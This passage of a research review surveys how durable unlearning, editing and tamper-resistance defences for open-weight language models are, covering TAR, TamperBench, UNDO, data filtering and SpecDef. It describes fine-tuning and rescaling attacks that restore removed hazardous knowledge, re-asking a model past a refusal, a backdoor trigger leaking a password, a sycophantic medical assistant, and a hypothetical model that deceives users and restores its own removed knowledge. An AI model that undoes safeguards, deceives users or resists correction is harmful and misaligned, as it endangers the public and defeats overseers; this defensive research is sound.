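TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 to 12 points in the chemistry and hacking tests, while RMU lowered it by less than two. Two of the 28 attacks also succeeded against TAR, using methods from the same family as LoRA that need little compute. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this weakness and expected later work to fix it easily. A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, did less well. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

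### The same defence under slightly different tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on the biology version of TAR. They used the original software and settings but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change chance details of the training. In the 2024 tests, two of these attacks had failed and the third had brought accuracy back to about 45%. For every attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model.

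The 2024 figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they were correct as single results. But someone trying to undo a safeguard can repeat the attack. If an attack works one time in three, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 87%.

Small changes to the training software and settings made the attacks even more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced this to the start of retraining, when the weights of a model protected by TAR tend to change so much that the model breaks. When training stayed stable through that stage, the knowledge came back consistently. TAR's protection apparently still depended on the first few steps, despite the change to L_TR.

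TAR had also left much of the knowledge in the weights. An early version scored near chance on bare multiple-choice questions, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a chat format and read the model's full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Retraining that version only on biology texts it was supposed to remember still restored most of its hazardous knowledge.

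The original team's summary of its tests also made TAR look safer. In biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset, and the headline figure averaged over all 28. An average is a poor guide to security because an adversary needs only one attack that works. Qi and colleagues suggest limiting claims the way manufacturers do when they rate safes. One certificate, for example, covers an attack by an expert using common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would state the attack methods, data and computing power it had withstood.

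These results help explain why Che and colleagues found TAR so resistant. Their attacks lasted at most 16 steps, while Qi and colleagues used 1,000. TAR can make a very short or careless attack harder, but not enough to stop someone who keeps trying.

### One standard for many defences

Defences are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 language models, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that complied with every request but lacked the knowledge to give useful answers.

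They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The released TAR model did best among the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its highest score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

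Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences, including Booster, changed the average score after malicious tampering by at most 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In early tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights, tampering worked about as well as it did on smaller ones.

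The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data of which 2% was harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings for this attack, it cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence they tried. Such a defence could therefore help a company whose customers fine-tune on data containing a few harmful examples, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

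Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence in their February 2026 abstract. In the version for an August conference, they dropped that recommendation and said that current defences largely fail. Both versions focus on fine-tuning, though they include one attack on activations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, since people running their own copy of a model can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) raises a similar concern.

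TamperBench measured whether models still refused harmful requests. A model that refuses may contain the knowledge needed to answer, so these results don't establish how well a developer can keep missing knowledge from returning.

### Choosing which activations to change

Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's activations, which retraining quickly restores. Xiao and colleagues tried to move the change into the minor components by removing the dominant ones from the calculation. For an activation h, their method computes

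P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k, for k = 0 to K − 1

The direction v₀ is the average activation on the material to be forgotten, and v₁ to v_{K−1} are the main directions in which activations vary around that average. The angle brackets measure how much of h lies in each direction. If h = (10, 0.3) and the method removes only the direction (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.3). The unlearning procedure scores only this remainder, so changing the large first number improves the score less.

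This method achieved larger gains with MLP Breaking and CIR than the modest ones with RMU described earlier. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward steps to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts, in per cent, after retraining Llama-3.1-8B on other facts it had unlearned.

| Method | Hacking | Biology | Years of events |
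|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, minor components | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

The full combination kept accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and targeting minor components adds a smaller but useful amount. To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middling or random directions instead. Accuracy on hacking questions after retraining was about 37%, no lower than with CIR alone.

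The number of directions removed also matters. On biology, removing only two left the model easier to restore than CIR alone did (36.7% accuracy against 29.7%), while removing between 4 and 32 kept accuracy at or below 26.4%. These are some of the most encouraging results for an edit that leaves a model useful. But TAR also did well in its creators' tests, so independent researchers need to try to undo this edit with more varied retraining. The test also doesn't measure how long the model would take to relearn the held-out facts from texts that state them.

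### Choosing which weights to change

Another approach is to examine the weights themselves. Earlier researchers proposed that an unlearned model is harder to restore the further its weights are from the originals. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out that random damage also moves the weights a long way. They propose a measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), that depends on where a change falls rather than on its overall size.

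Suppose W_ij is a weight that multiplies incoming activation j. Let f_j be the size of that activation on text the model should forget and r_j its size on text the model should remember. Each weight gets two importance scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| r_j / f_j

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. F is high for weights that matter more to the forgotten material, and R is high for weights that matter more to everything else. If D contains the squared change in each weight, then

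FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is 1 when two sets of numbers follow the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.5. The first has activations of 4 on the forgotten text and 1 on the rest, and the second has 1 and 4, so F = (2, 0.125) and R = (0.125, 2). An edit that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94. An edit that changes both equally scores zero, however large the change.

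Fine-tuning changes a weight only when the training text activates its input, so an edit to weights that ordinary text rarely uses should survive training on ordinary text. The argument is weaker when someone trains on the material the edit was meant to remove, because that activates the edited weights again.

Chen and colleagues trained 30 unlearned models on a mixture of forgotten and ordinary text, then compared the models' scores with how much forgotten text they regained. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 means that models with higher scores always regained less. Without the models made using the researchers' own editing method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG is better at telling concentrated edits from diffuse ones than at ranking diffuse edits, and most unlearning edits are diffuse. FRAG measures relative importance, because nearly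 every weight contributes something to both kinds of text.

Their editing method, Forget-Retain Pruning, applies the same idea by setting the selected weights to zero. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as percentages. The retraining here used only ordinary text.

| Method | Hacking questions, before retraining | After retraining | MMLU, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
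| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

The pruned model did not regain its knowledge of hacking, but pruning had left much of that knowledge in place and lowered the model's general ability by 12 points. In a harder test with invented authors, Chen and colleagues retrained a smaller model on the forgotten material as well as ordinary text. A score for how much of the material the model could reproduce rose from 0.105 to 0.742 after RMU, but only from 0.099 to 0.201 after a milder form of pruning. The same training raised the score from 0.064 to 0.071 for a model that had never seen the authors, so even a well-placed edit left the material easier to recover than if the model had never learned it.

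### Copying the behaviour into new weights

If old weights make knowledge easy to restore, a developer can keep the model's behaviour and discard the weights. Distillation, a common way to make smaller or cheaper models, can do this by training a student model to reproduce a teacher's predictions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed why the student's starting weights matter.

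Researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the English-only model's predictions almost perfectly on both languages. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster. The other took about as long as the English-only model.

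In the experiment, two models that behaved almost identically differed greatly in how easily they regained a language. This is unusually clear evidence that durability can't be judged from a model's answers. The experiment also shows that even a perfect target for unlearning does not ensure a durable change if training starts from weights that hold the unwanted ability.

Developers rarely have a perfect teacher like the English-only model, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students learned the teachers' useful abilities and were much slower to regain the suppressed ones. In some tests they were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. Results were weaker when the teacher was poor. One RMU model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and its student was less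 resistant.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. Training the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged unlearned model then restores the useful abilities without directly teaching the unwanted ones. A larger α makes the unwanted abilities harder to recover but requires more repair.

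At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. These results come from language and arithmetic tests on small models that the researchers trained themselves.

The evidence is weaker for a model closer to those people use. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but this test doesn't show that UNDO would match filtering on a large model.

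### Storing knowledge where it can be removed

A developer who expects to remove some knowledge later can plan for it during the original training. In 2024, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a method for this called gradient routing. The developer labels some of the training text and reserves part of the network for it. When the model trains on labelled text, the training program blocks updates to chosen weights outside the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part. Selective gradient masking, from 2025, develops the same idea.

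Nobody knows every place where an ordinarily trained model stores a fact, which is a problem for ordinary edits. Training the model to keep unwanted knowledge in reserved weights, then deleting those weights, would get around this. The developer could also keep a complete copy for trusted users. But deletion works only if the unwanted knowledge ended up in the reserved weights. Some could leak into the rest of the model through unlabelled text, and the reserved weights could come to support useful abilities. The developer also has to choose what to isolate before training begins.

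### Never teaching it

Filtering removes unwanted text from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of technical terms to filter out text about hazardous biology. In one version, documents containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier and were removed if the classifier flagged them. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

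The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, while most earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking on an unfiltered model.

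This is much stronger evidence of durability than there is for any of the edits, although 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The models were first trained on 550 billion tokens, so the longest attack used about 0.05% as much text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, and note that a widely used set of hazard-related texts and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. No one yet knows how much data an adversary would need.

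Filtering has other limits that more training data or stricter rules won't fix. A filtered model can still use a hazardous passage that someone puts in its prompt. Filtering also seems less suited to behaviour than to specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on specific facts.

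The main experiments covered one subject and used 6.9-billion-parameter models that the researchers had not trained to follow instructions. One kind of attack on the activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge complete answers without seeing the options. The attack may therefore have taught the model to guess better without restoring any knowledge of biology.

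### Are the most durable options still edits?

Filtering happens before there is a trained model to change, so it is not an edit. The training stage of gradient routing isn't one either, but deleting the reserved weights afterwards is an edit that the developer has prepared for. Distilling into random weights produces a new model, but it needs an edited model as a teacher. UNDO covers the range between leaving the edited weights unchanged (α = 0) and replacing them completely (α = 1).

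On current evidence, a developer who wants a change to last has to give up much of the compute that editing saves over retraining. UNDO's strongest results still take more than half as much compute as retraining. However, a company that already plans to distil its model can unlearn first with little extra compute. It can also do this after discovering a problem in a finished model, when filtering the training data would mean retraining from scratch.

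Edits can also protect against attacks that filtering doesn't stop. Circuit breaking, for example, helps a model resist hazardous passages in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted attacks better than either did alone, except when someone fine-tuned the model and then put a hazardous passage in the prompt.

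## Is there a limit in principle to how durable a change can be?

Someone with a model's weights, suitable data and enough computing power can train the model to do whatever a model of its kind can do. In the extreme case, they can replace every weight with a random number and train from scratch, so that nothing the developer did to the old weights makes any difference.

### Durability as a cost

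Durability is therefore a cost, and the natural yardstick is the cost of building the ability without the edited model. If undoing an edit cost more than that, people would leave the edited model alone:

cost of the ability = min(cost of undoing the edit, cost of the cheapest other route)

The other route may be to download a comparable unedited model, if one is public. Otherwise, it may mean teaching the subject to a model that never learned it or, at worst, training a new model from scratch.

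Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, measure protection by a factor κ (kappa):

C(g → p) ≥ κ C(f → p)

Here f is the original model, g is the protected one, and C is the fewest hours of processor time needed to train a model to performance p on some task. If κ is 10, training the protected model takes at least ten times as long. The adversary may use any method and knows how the protection works, but C includes the time spent on failed trial runs. No protection can withstand someone with the resources to train an equivalent model or distil one from the protected model's outputs. Distilling helps the adversary most when the developer has only made the model hard to train, because if the model has unlearned something, the copy usually lacks it too.

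Even a large increase in the fine-tuning needed to undo a change can be a small obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so ten times as many might cost a few hundred. Only one person has to pay this, because they can share the resulting model.

### The same output at different speeds

To make an edit harder to undo, a developer needs to know what makes training fast or slow. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, so its output is a × b × x. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, so no one can distinguish them by testing the model's answers.

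They respond very differently to training. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which is bx for a and ax for b. If e is the gap between the output and its target, one small step of size η changes the output by about

η e x² (a² + b²)

The last factor is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. With x = 1, a target of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the output moves from 1 to 1.002 in the first case and from 1 to 1.100 in the second. Two models that behave identically can therefore differ fiftyfold in how fast they change. The two students that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only model are a realistic example, since one learned Korean much faster than the other.

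The person doing the training can remove much of this difference by increasing the step size for the slower model or by rescaling its weights. The faster model can't take much larger steps and is the first to break down as the step size grows. Above about 0.02, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error, so training makes the model worse.

### Slowing training by shaping the weights

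Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this breakdown as a defence. They make the model so sensitive in some directions that any training step large enough to be useful ruins it.

In their analysis, the speed of training depends on L, a limit on how sharply the error surface can curve. A safe step size is about 1/L. If the surface is bowl-shaped, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to succeed after k steps, where

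k ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is the error the adversary will accept. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

This number of steps is always enough, but training may need far fewer. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise this objection to similar reasoning in earlier work. Suppose the error has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. A step size of 0.01 corrects the first weight in one step but closes only 1% of the second weight's remaining gap per step, so halving that gap takes 69 steps. Training is slow only if the adversary needs to change the second weight. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the size of the slopes matters as well as the curvature, and that a developer who wants to slow harmful training should try to make those slopes small.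 Their proof also assumes a bowl-shaped surface, which a language model doesn't have.

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training before turning to curvature. A developer could look for weights that training can't escape, but these are rare and hard to find, and adding noise to training can get past them. Moving the weights far from any useful setting has also worked poorly. For curvature, they proved that the sharpest curvature has a lower limit that rises with the largest component of a weight matrix, so a developer can raise the curvature by enlarging that component.

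Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest components of a few matrices by a number α and inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the model's output stays the same, as it does when a grows and b shrinks. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes under 15 seconds.

SpecDef was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model regained more than 60% accuracy on the subject in 20 to 120 training steps, depending on the step size. With SpecDef's α at 10,000, training broke down within about 20 steps at all five step sizes tested. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even with α at one billion.

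SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer could slow only harmful fine-tuning. They analysed a simple case in which the adversary trains one linear layer on top of a fixed linear model. The answer depends on how far the harmful and ordinary data vary in different directions. If the directions match perfectly, no weights can make both harmful training as slow as possible and ordinary training as fast as possible. We therefore expect selective slowing to be hardest where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, as they do in much of biology.

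### What an informed adversary can do

Someone who knows about SpecDef can easily defeat it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could restore each original matrix by multiplying the enlarged one by the layer that cancels the enlargement. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that rescaling in general has the same weakness, because anyone can inspect the sizes of the weights and rebalance them.

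A developer might try to hide the change better, so Rosati and colleagues looked for a result that covers the whole approach. They first prove that only the weight matrices allow a developer to raise the curvature without limit. This assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the network's other operations don't greatly magnify them. They then prove that an adversary can always spread an enlarged component over several layers. If M is the largest component in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1)n layers reduces it to

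M^(1/k)

For example, splitting one layer into three turns a component of one million into three of 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is one million. The output doesn't change, but training can use much larger steps.

The table shows a test on Llama-3.1-8B with one protected layer. Each entry gives the number of steps the model took to pass 60% on hazardous biology.

| Layers added by the adversary | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
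|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Broke down | Broke down | Broke down |
| 1 | 130 | Broke down | Broke down |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Broke down |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Raising α a thousandfold, from one million to one billion, meant the adversary needed one more layer. Protecting every layer was more effective. In a model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef required about four times as many weights at α = 100,000, six times at one million and ten times at ten million. These multiples are on top of the doubling in size that SpecDef itself causes. In the case with reported timings, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

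The theorem gives an upper bound on the resources needed to undo the slowdown, and some defences, such as SpecDef, take less to undo. It applies to defences that work by slowing training. If a model lacks some knowledge, the adversary also has to find data that contains it, and extra layers don't help with that.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, with no adversary, from a security regime, where motivated people try to undo the protection. In the safety regime, SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally removing a safeguard while fine-tuning, though it would also stop the fine-tuning. In the security regime, slowing training deters people with little skill or money, but they say it can't guarantee security and wouldn't stop a state determined to develop weapons.

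### No information, but one-step recovery

Removing the target information completely doesn't guarantee that recovery will be slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* for standards such as Deeb and Roger's, under which the weights must reveal nothing about the missing answer.

The proof uses a very small model. The input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the right answer is always X. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. If the developer never used the relevant data in training, the weights contain no information about that data either, so both measures of information are zero.

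An adversary trains this model on the squared error, which is ½(a − 1)² for any set of examples. The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, after which the model answers every question correctly.

This counterexample rules out a universal guarantee based on information alone. Any such guarantee that covers this model and this kind of training can establish only that recovery takes at least one step. The proof doesn't imply that a real language model would recover in one step, because it depends on a well-chosen step size and on a task with a single rule that the input already makes easy to learn.

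An adversary still has to supply each separate fact that was removed, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded. But the model may relearn these facts quickly.

A model with two weights, a and b, and output abX shows why the developer's choice of edit matters. Setting (a, b) to either (0, 1) or (0, 0) makes the output always zero. From (0, 1), one gradient descent step of size 1 reaches (1, 1), which gives the correct output, X. Gradient descent never moves the weights from (0, 0), because the gradient there is zero. But (0, 0) gives no real protection, because anyone with the weights can change b by hand and then retrain.

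Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that any guarantee that relies on something rescaling leaves unchanged, such as a model's outputs or the information in them, must hold for the fastest rescaled version an adversary can reach.

### Tests on filtered and unlearned models

To see how much rescaling matters in practice, the researchers used two models from O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering. In each attention step, a model multiplies two sets of activations, called queries and keys. The researchers multiplied the query weights by α and divided the key weights by α, which leaves the outputs the same. They then trained each model for 293 steps on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over three runs.

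| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling the weights made the filtered model learn the training questions as well as the unfiltered one, and made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Comparisons of recovery speed can therefore depend on how a developer scaled the weights.

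Rosati and colleagues have too little evidence for their suggestion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers allow for this. They used a single step size and report no attempt to speed up the unfiltered model, which still led by six points on the held-out questions. O'Brien and colleagues had also trained their models on biology texts, so the two studies tested different ways of recovering the knowledge.

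A separate experiment shows how much the step size matters. The researchers attached a small trainable part to a fixed language model and set it so that it gave no information about the categories of news articles. At full scale, it typically passed 70% accuracy after one training step. With its input scaled down to 2%, reaching that accuracy took 306 steps of the same size. A step size 2,500 times larger would cancel the difference exactly, because the effect of a step shrinks with the square of the scale (0.02² = 1/2,500).

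They also rescaled a small language model that had unlearned two categories of news. It recovered in 25 steps instead of 280, using the best result from three step sizes in each case. The largest step size worked best in both cases, so an even larger one might have narrowed the gap. The experiment was run only once.

The same experiment complicates the use of a never-taught model as a benchmark. A version that had not been trained on the news categories learned the two targets in about 75 steps, because its general knowledge of language made the task easy, while the unlearned versions took 252 on average. If an ability is easy to teach, a model can relearn it quickly even after perfect removal.

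### What the limits leave open

These results don't rule out useful delays. Sakamoto and colleagues created one by replacing each feed-forward step with a chain of more than 140 thin layers that gives nearly the same output. Training the model then requires storing or recomputing every layer's activations, which can be discarded immediately when the model is only being run. In a model with 600 million weights, the protected version needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best result as the ordinary version needed to match it. Recomputing activations adds a third to the compute needed to train the protected version, so it takes at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much compute in total for the training they tested.

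The protection lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%, and it also increases the computation needed for harmless fine-tuning. An adversary can convert the layers back with roughly as much computation as the developer used to replace them, then share the result. Protections that are more difficult to reverse may be hard to find. In a test on a small image classifier, Sakamoto and colleagues tried to use training to find weights that gave the same output but had sharper curvature. The search failed, although they could construct such weights by simple rescaling.

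A guarantee against an adversary with a limited budget also remains possible, but it has to set limits on the adversary's training as well as describe the released model. These limits could cover which weights the adversary may change, the step sizes, the data and the number of steps. The developer would then have to prove that no permitted training run makes enough progress at any point, including after rescaling. Rosati and colleagues have a theorem about how quickly some models must recover, but a guarantee of resistance needs the opposite, a minimum recovery time that no permitted method can beat.

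Another way around the limit is to withhold part of what an adversary needs. The February paper on slowing training suggests tying models to secure hardware or encrypting them. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. They add that such a release would not be open in the usual sense, because users could not run the full model independently.

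## For which uses is editing a credible control?

The protection an edit gives depends mostly on who can change the weights afterwards. There is little time to get this right for published weights, because Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had reached only 93 days earlier.

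| Who has access | What an edit adds | Who could undo it | Could the provider notice and repair a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who can only send prompts | A second barrier if a filter or instruction fails | Only the provider | Yes, if it keeps testing |
| Customers of a fine-tuning service | A barrier that changing the instructions doesn't remove | Customers, by accident or on purpose | Yes, by testing after each job |
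| Anyone, because the weights are public | A default that stays on after users remove the filters | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | It might notice, but it can't repair existing copies |
| A thief with a copy of the weights | The only safeguard that comes with the copy | The thief | Not in the stolen copy |

### Models that stay on the provider's machines

Editing is a credible control when users can only send prompts, because only the provider can change the weights. But this is also where the provider has the most alternatives to editing, since these users can't remove its filters or system prompt either.

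An edit is most useful as a second barrier behind a filter. Barez and colleagues point out that simple filters are fast but easy to evade, while better ones use more computing power and delay the answer. An edit adds no computation or delay when the model answers, and it still works when a prompt gets past the filter. But it is less flexible, because it applies to everyone who uses that copy of the weights, whereas a provider can let a verified biologist past a filter.

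Edits can also fail without anyone noticing. A filter can record each request it blocks, whereas an edited model just gives a different answer. Barez and colleagues warn, for example, that certain prompts may still elicit some of the knowledge that PISCES was used to erase, with no sign that anything is wrong. A provider that relies on an edit therefore has to keep testing it, preferably on samples of real conversations.

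Steering is an alternative whenever the provider controls each run. Barez and colleagues consider it generally more effective than knowledge editing at this stage, and simpler. But results vary by task, and the edit against orders to lie beat steering on average in single exchanges. Barez and colleagues see steering as a complement to edits and don't recommend relying on it alone.

Steering a model and rewriting a fact in it suit different faults. In one of the survey's examples, a medical assistant tells someone who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it was probably stress when the person objects. No single wrong fact causes this, so steering against flattery in every answer makes more sense than rewriting a fact. The survey lists editing as a promising way to correct knowledge that is wrong, outdated or inappropriate. To keep hazardous abilities out of a model, it instead lists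 filtering the training data and other measures during training.

Even for a discrete fault, an edit may not be the best repair. Barez and colleagues imagine a web service whose model reveals an administrator's password when a prompt contains a secret trigger, and explain how a ROME edit could make the model stop before revealing it. The provider could also filter out the trigger, which worked better than editing in the earlier study of backdoors. With either repair, the provider should also change the password, since the model might still reveal the old one in some other way.

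Fine-tuning services are harder to protect because a customer's training can weaken an edit. But the provider still runs the machines, so it can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model, reapply the edit if necessary and refuse to serve a model that still fails. Editing is a credible control here only if the provider tests the model after every job.

An edit is a poor control when some customers legitimately need what it suppresses. A hospital laboratory might want to fine-tune a model on texts about dangerous pathogens. The provider can't tell from the weights whether to allow that, so it has to check who the customer is.

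### Published and stolen weights

Casper and colleagues consider protecting open-weight models an unsolved technical problem. They report that in tests by outside teams, the most resistant unlearning and safety-training methods withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An edit meant to stop an image model from generating nudity therefore has to withstand people who already retrain such models.

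In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly argued that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse, and sometimes users can get past refusals without reversing it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

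AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. An edit that took months to undo would lengthen that time. Most edits that researchers have tried to reverse would add hours at best. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Editing is still useful in published models when the person holding the weights has no reason to undo it. For example, a company building a children's drawing app wants an edit that prevents nudity to work, and may forget to install a filter. The model's developer should warn the company that fine-tuning the model could weaken the edit.

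Removing private information or hazardous knowledge is a different case, because someone may want to recover it. Patil and colleagues recovered many deleted facts without changing any weights, so an edit is weak protection for a password or medical record in a model that anyone can download. For hazardous knowledge, the evidence for filtering the training data is much stronger, though an edit such as circuit breaking can add protection.

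Giving models false beliefs about hazardous procedures is no more settled. Casper and colleagues see unresolved problems with how well such edits generalise, whether they work at scale and how they interfere with other safeguards. They say researchers still need to demonstrate realistic uses. A wrong answer could also endanger someone who asks for safety reasons.

Before publishing a model, developers can learn more about an edit by widening access in stages, for example by first offering the model through a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues note that developers doing this would usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people might misuse the model once it is public. If customers quickly undo the edit, the developer can still change its plans.

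A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the edit too, but not necessarily the filters or steering code around the model. The edit might hinder someone who only wants to run the model as it is, but anyone with the hardware to run a stolen frontier model can probably fine-tune it too. The thief might also find an unedited version on the same servers, since developers often keep earlier versions. The provider can't repair the stolen copy even if it notices the theft, so it should put far more effort into securing the weights, including the old ones, than into editing them.

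### Editing as an alignment method

Some researchers hope to go beyond blocking particular outputs and use editing for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. An online forum essay, *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, argues that rewriting facts won't achieve this.

Its example is a chatbot that should not help people find poisonous mushrooms. The developer lists every poisonous species and where it grows, then replaces each of those facts with something uninformative. The essay raises several objections:

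- The list will probably be incomplete, and a single missed association could give the information away.
- A user can supply the missing facts in the prompt.
- If the model had a goal of harming people, the edit would leave that goal in place. The model could still persuade someone that foraging is easy and warnings are exaggerated.
- A more capable model might notice that its knowledge is inconsistent and try to restore what is missing.

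The first two objections apply to today's models, and the tests of edits against varied inputs support them. The last two depend on a model having harmful goals or resisting changes, so they matter less for an ordinary chatbot. A simpler problem with the example is that a model that doesn't know death caps are poisonous can't warn someone who is about to eat one.

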